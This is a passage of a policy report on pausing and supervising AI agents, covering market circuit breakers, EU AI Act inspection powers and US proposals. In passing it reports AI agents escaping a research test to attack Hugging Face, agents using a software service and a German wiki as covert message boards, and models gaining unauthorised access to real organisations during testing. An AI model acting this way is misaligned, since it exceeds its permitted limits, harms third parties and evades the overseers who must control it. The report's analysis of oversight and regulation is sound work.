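China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of those days it was open for less than half an hour. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the second limit closed the market. The government suspended the rule that night. The two limits were close together and Chinese shares often moved by several per cent, so the choice of limits probably did more harm than having limits at all.

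A pause also has to cover enough of the market. CME's five-second pause gave every E-mini trader the same chance to come back. Individual firms that switched off their own programs that afternoon protected themselves but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

Damage can also occur without prices moving enough to trigger a trading pause. During Knight Capital's software failure in 2012, most of the affected stocks stayed within the limits, so the market kept trading while the firm's losses grew.

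### What changes when the traders are AI agents

Groups of AI agents share the features that made the flash crash hard to explain. They react to each other faster than people can follow, their owners keep the details private, and each agent can behave as usual while the group causes harm. A way to pause the agents without having to understand them is therefore attractive. OpenAI's 35-second stop order gives the company something similar for its own agents.

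Nobody has that power over agents from many companies. A firm can trade the E-mini only by sending CME a message in a format CME defines, under a user ID that CME can trace and block. But an agent can write an email, edit a website, run a program or rent another computer, so closing one channel may only move the activity to another. OpenAI's agents have already used a software service and a German wiki as message boards.

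Payment networks are probably the closest thing agents have to an exchange. If agents' payments to a merchant suddenly rose to twenty times their normal level, a card company could hold them for ten minutes without seeing any agent's instructions. This might stop a run of duplicate orders, but it wouldn't stop an agent from offering a stranger malicious code, because that involves no payment and needs to succeed only once.

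Choosing a limit is also easier in a market. A share price is a single number that everyone can see, and years of trading show how far it normally moves. A hospital's AI agents might book appointments, order drugs and answer patients, and no single number would show that they were going wrong. Stopping them all could itself be dangerous, whereas most investors can wait fifteen minutes to sell. Some harm, such as the theft of a patient's records, also can't be undone the way exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010.

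A common record of agents' actions would face the same problems as the CAT, and they would be harder to solve. The CAT stores prices, quantities and times in fixed fields, for firms that already had to register with a regulator, and it still took fourteen years. Agents' logs contain ordinary language, often about health, money or business plans, and deleting the names would not make that text anonymous. A narrower record is more realistic. Companies could report only payments and hand-offs between agents, under shared identifiers. They could keep the text themselves until an investigator with legal authority asked for it, much as brokers now keep their customers' names.

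## Inspection powers under the EU AI Act

American financial regulators have a legal right to demand a broker's records. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had no such right and saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the right to inspect general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

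### From a request for documents to a fine

The table lists the Commission's main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It is based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
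| 92 | Evaluate a model through a programming interface, its source code or other technical means | The documents were not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request measures to comply with the Act or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to reply |

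A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. An evaluation can follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission announced their appointment in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The Act gives little detail about what an evaluation involves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, provides more. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every kind of access the provider's own employees have. Formally, this is far more access than most outside auditors have had.

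These powers depend on the threat of a fine. None of the four articles lets officials search a company's offices. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to €600 million if its turnover is €20 billion, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A company with something very damaging to hide might prefer to pay the fine, although the Commission could then try to restrict its model in the EU.

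The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and end the case.

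### Outside testing and incident reports

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains much of the detail about what providers should do. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Signatories with the most advanced models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Few organisations do this work, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

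Signatories also agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

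The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The agents that filled a German wiki with messages probably caused none of these. OpenAI did report that episode to the Commission, but a company that read the definition strictly might not have reported it, even though it was an important warning.

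### Logs and human oversight for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 21 lets authorities ask providers for them.

Article 14 requires AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers need to understand the system's limits and be able to overrule it or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The safe state matters for agents, since stopping one in the middle of a payment or a software update may leave accounts or software in an inconsistent state. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

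None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Many agents will still fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. A hiring agent would probably need logs, but an agent that buys steel brackets would not.

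### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission started using its powers within weeks. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 providers had received requests for information by the end of August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

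Two incidents from the summer were of particular interest: the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed the inquiries on 14 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. Other companies may face the same questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a hacking test in which a Google model got into the systems of three real companies.

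On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

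The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand documents and carry out evaluations before opening a formal investigation, which would be a step toward a fine. The Commission could therefore already ask OpenAI for access to the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would have to restore the deactivated model first, and it could object that the Act doesn't cover the model.

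### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a provider places it on the market. A model reaches the market when someone first supplies it in the EU as part of a business, whether or not customers pay. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that point (reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

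Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no case. According to Huxiu, they reason that a provider's duties to test its model, secure it and report incidents begin when the model reaches the market. If OpenAI never released the research model and was still testing it when it escaped, those duties had not begun. According to Huxiu's commentary, this is a flaw in a law written with finished products in mind.

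Others read the Act more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public. Article 55 partly supports this by requiring providers of the most advanced models to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code of Practice applies these duties throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so on this view they have to consider what earlier versions of those models might do in the laboratory. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources made a similar argument, saying the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

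The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the definition describes a planned trial, and OpenAI meant them to stay inside the test. This limit on the exemption therefore looks like weak ground for a case against OpenAI.

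The Commission may have a better argument based on timing, because the exemption covers only tests that take place before a model reaches the market. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If that model was already on sale in the EU, or if Anthropic's model was on sale there when it broke into the three organisations, the Commission could pursue those tests without settling how the Act applies to unreleased models. For models that are never released, the companies' reading of the Act seems stronger.

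Another argument for the exemption is that companies run these tests to find dangerous abilities before customers do, and they may run fewer of them or disclose less if they expect a fine when one goes wrong. But the owner of a server hacked during a test never agreed to take part, and the damage is the same whether or not the model is on sale. Article 2(8) still requires such research to comply with other EU rules, such as those on data protection.

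### What the powers may not reach

A company could keep its best model for its own staff indefinitely. The Act's recitals are explanatory passages that courts use to interpret the law. One of them excuses purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot would arguably not qualify. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and the Commission first has to learn that the model exists. Its best chance may be the AI Office's online tool for whistleblowers.

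Supervision is divided when a deployment joins several companies' agents. The Commission supervises the general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them. If a German manufacturer's agent bought brackets from an Italian supplier's agent, the Commission could examine the two models and two national authorities might each examine one agent, but nobody would have a duty to examine the negotiation as a whole. Article 25 requires component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide, but only for components of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that rules for individual models and systems are likely to miss risks that arise only when agents operate in real settings.

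A provider also can't hand over records it doesn't have. If a bank keeps its AI logs in its own cloud account, the Commission can learn from the provider what the model is able to do, but not what it did for the bank. The Act's duties to keep logs apply only to logs under a company's control. And because the Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, it gives no power to inspect a classified network.

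Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office, which will do the inspecting, employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. If the unit had to examine replies from 30 providers at once, it would have little more than one person for each.

The Commission can hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but it counts against some of the people with the most relevant experience, such as Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI. The Scientific Panel can also help, though its members serve in a personal capacity and mostly have jobs elsewhere. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special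 meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models and how well people can monitor them.

### Rules and proposals in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more clearly than the EU AI Act but gives the state much less access. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess whether using those models internally could cause a catastrophe, and to send a summary to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The office can learn about a model that the public has never heard of, but it has no right under the law to examine the model or check the summary against internal records.

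Huxiu notes that most of the law's other disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model, and adds that an Illinois law also covers development. SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

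The newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law yet. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

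The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, goes furthest on inspection by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. METR and Apollo already have people at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only by invitation. Government evaluators would not need an invitation, but they could grow too close to the engineers they worked with, so an agency would probably need to rotate them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

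### Trade secrets, cost and security

The EU's rules are meant to stop inspectors from revealing how companies build their models. Outside experts have to keep what they see confidential and maintain security procedures, and a provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased. If the Commission's file contains another company's secrets, the provider under investigation normally sees a redacted version. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full documents, and they have to tell the Commission if they take a job with an AI company within three years of the investigation. These rules deal well with deliberate disclosure, but they can't stop experts from remembering the training methods they see.

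Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a thorough outside audit would cost several million dollars a year, which is little compared with the cost of developing an advanced model. The burden would be heavier for a small provider, but the Act reserves its most demanding duties for models that pose a systemic risk. Cost may be a bigger constraint on the Commission. The outsiders who read the Hugging Face transcripts relied on free computing credits from OpenAI. The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand access that is fast enough for its tests, but does not specify who pays for the computing.

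The security objection is harder to dismiss, because a copy of a model's weights on a government server would be a valuable target for thieves and foreign spies. Inspectors can avoid making a copy by working on the company's own machines, which the regulation allows by providing for employee-level access.

The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logs that could track its inspectors, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a company could watch which questions the inspectors asked and train its model to answer them well. But switching off the logs also removes the company's usual means of noticing a stolen password or a dishonest expert. If weights leaked during an inspection, neither side could easily prove who was responsible. A sealed log that a third party would open only after a suspected breach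 could protect both sides, but the regulation does not require one.
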